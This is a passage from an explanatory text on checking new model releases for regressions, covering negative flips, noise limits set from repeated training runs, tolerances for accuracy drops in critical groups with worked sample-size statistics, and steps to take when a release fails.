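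For the whole set, the developer sets the noise limit from repeated samples or repeated training runs, as in the earlier control for chance losses. Yan and colleagues found 6.44% negative flips from retraining alone, so a fixed limit such as "no more than 2% negative flips" would block almost every release of a model like theirs.

The tolerance for a fall in accuracy depends on how much harm a failure would do, so it should be set before anyone sees the results. For critical groups, the new model should pass only if the data rule out a fall larger than the tolerance. Suppose a group has 200 examples, and the new model fails on 5% that the old model got right but succeeds on 4% that the old model got wrong. The net fall is 1 point with a standard error of 2.1 points, so the data rule out, at the 95% level, only falls larger than about 4.5 points. The model passes with a tolerance of 5 points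 but fails with a tolerance of 3. To pass at 3 with the same rates, the group would need about 610 examples.

This strict rule produces many false alarms in small groups. Suppose a model's competence hasn't changed, but by chance it gets 4.5% of the examples in a 200-example group newly wrong and another 4.5% newly right. It has about a 24% chance of failing a 5-point tolerance. With 800 examples, the chance is about 0.1%. The strict rule therefore suits a few large, critical groups. For the others, the developer can check any suspicious fall on fresh examples.

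When a release fails, the easiest check is whether the output format has changed, since that can look like lost knowledge. If the loss is real, the developer can try an earlier checkpoint, a mixture weighted for the affected group, or another training run with broader replay. The repaired model must pass the whole check, including the groups that were fine before, because a repair can move the errors elsewhere, as it did with Ricci and colleagues' new classes. After several attempts, the developer also needs fresh test items, since a model can eventually pass a fixed set by luck.
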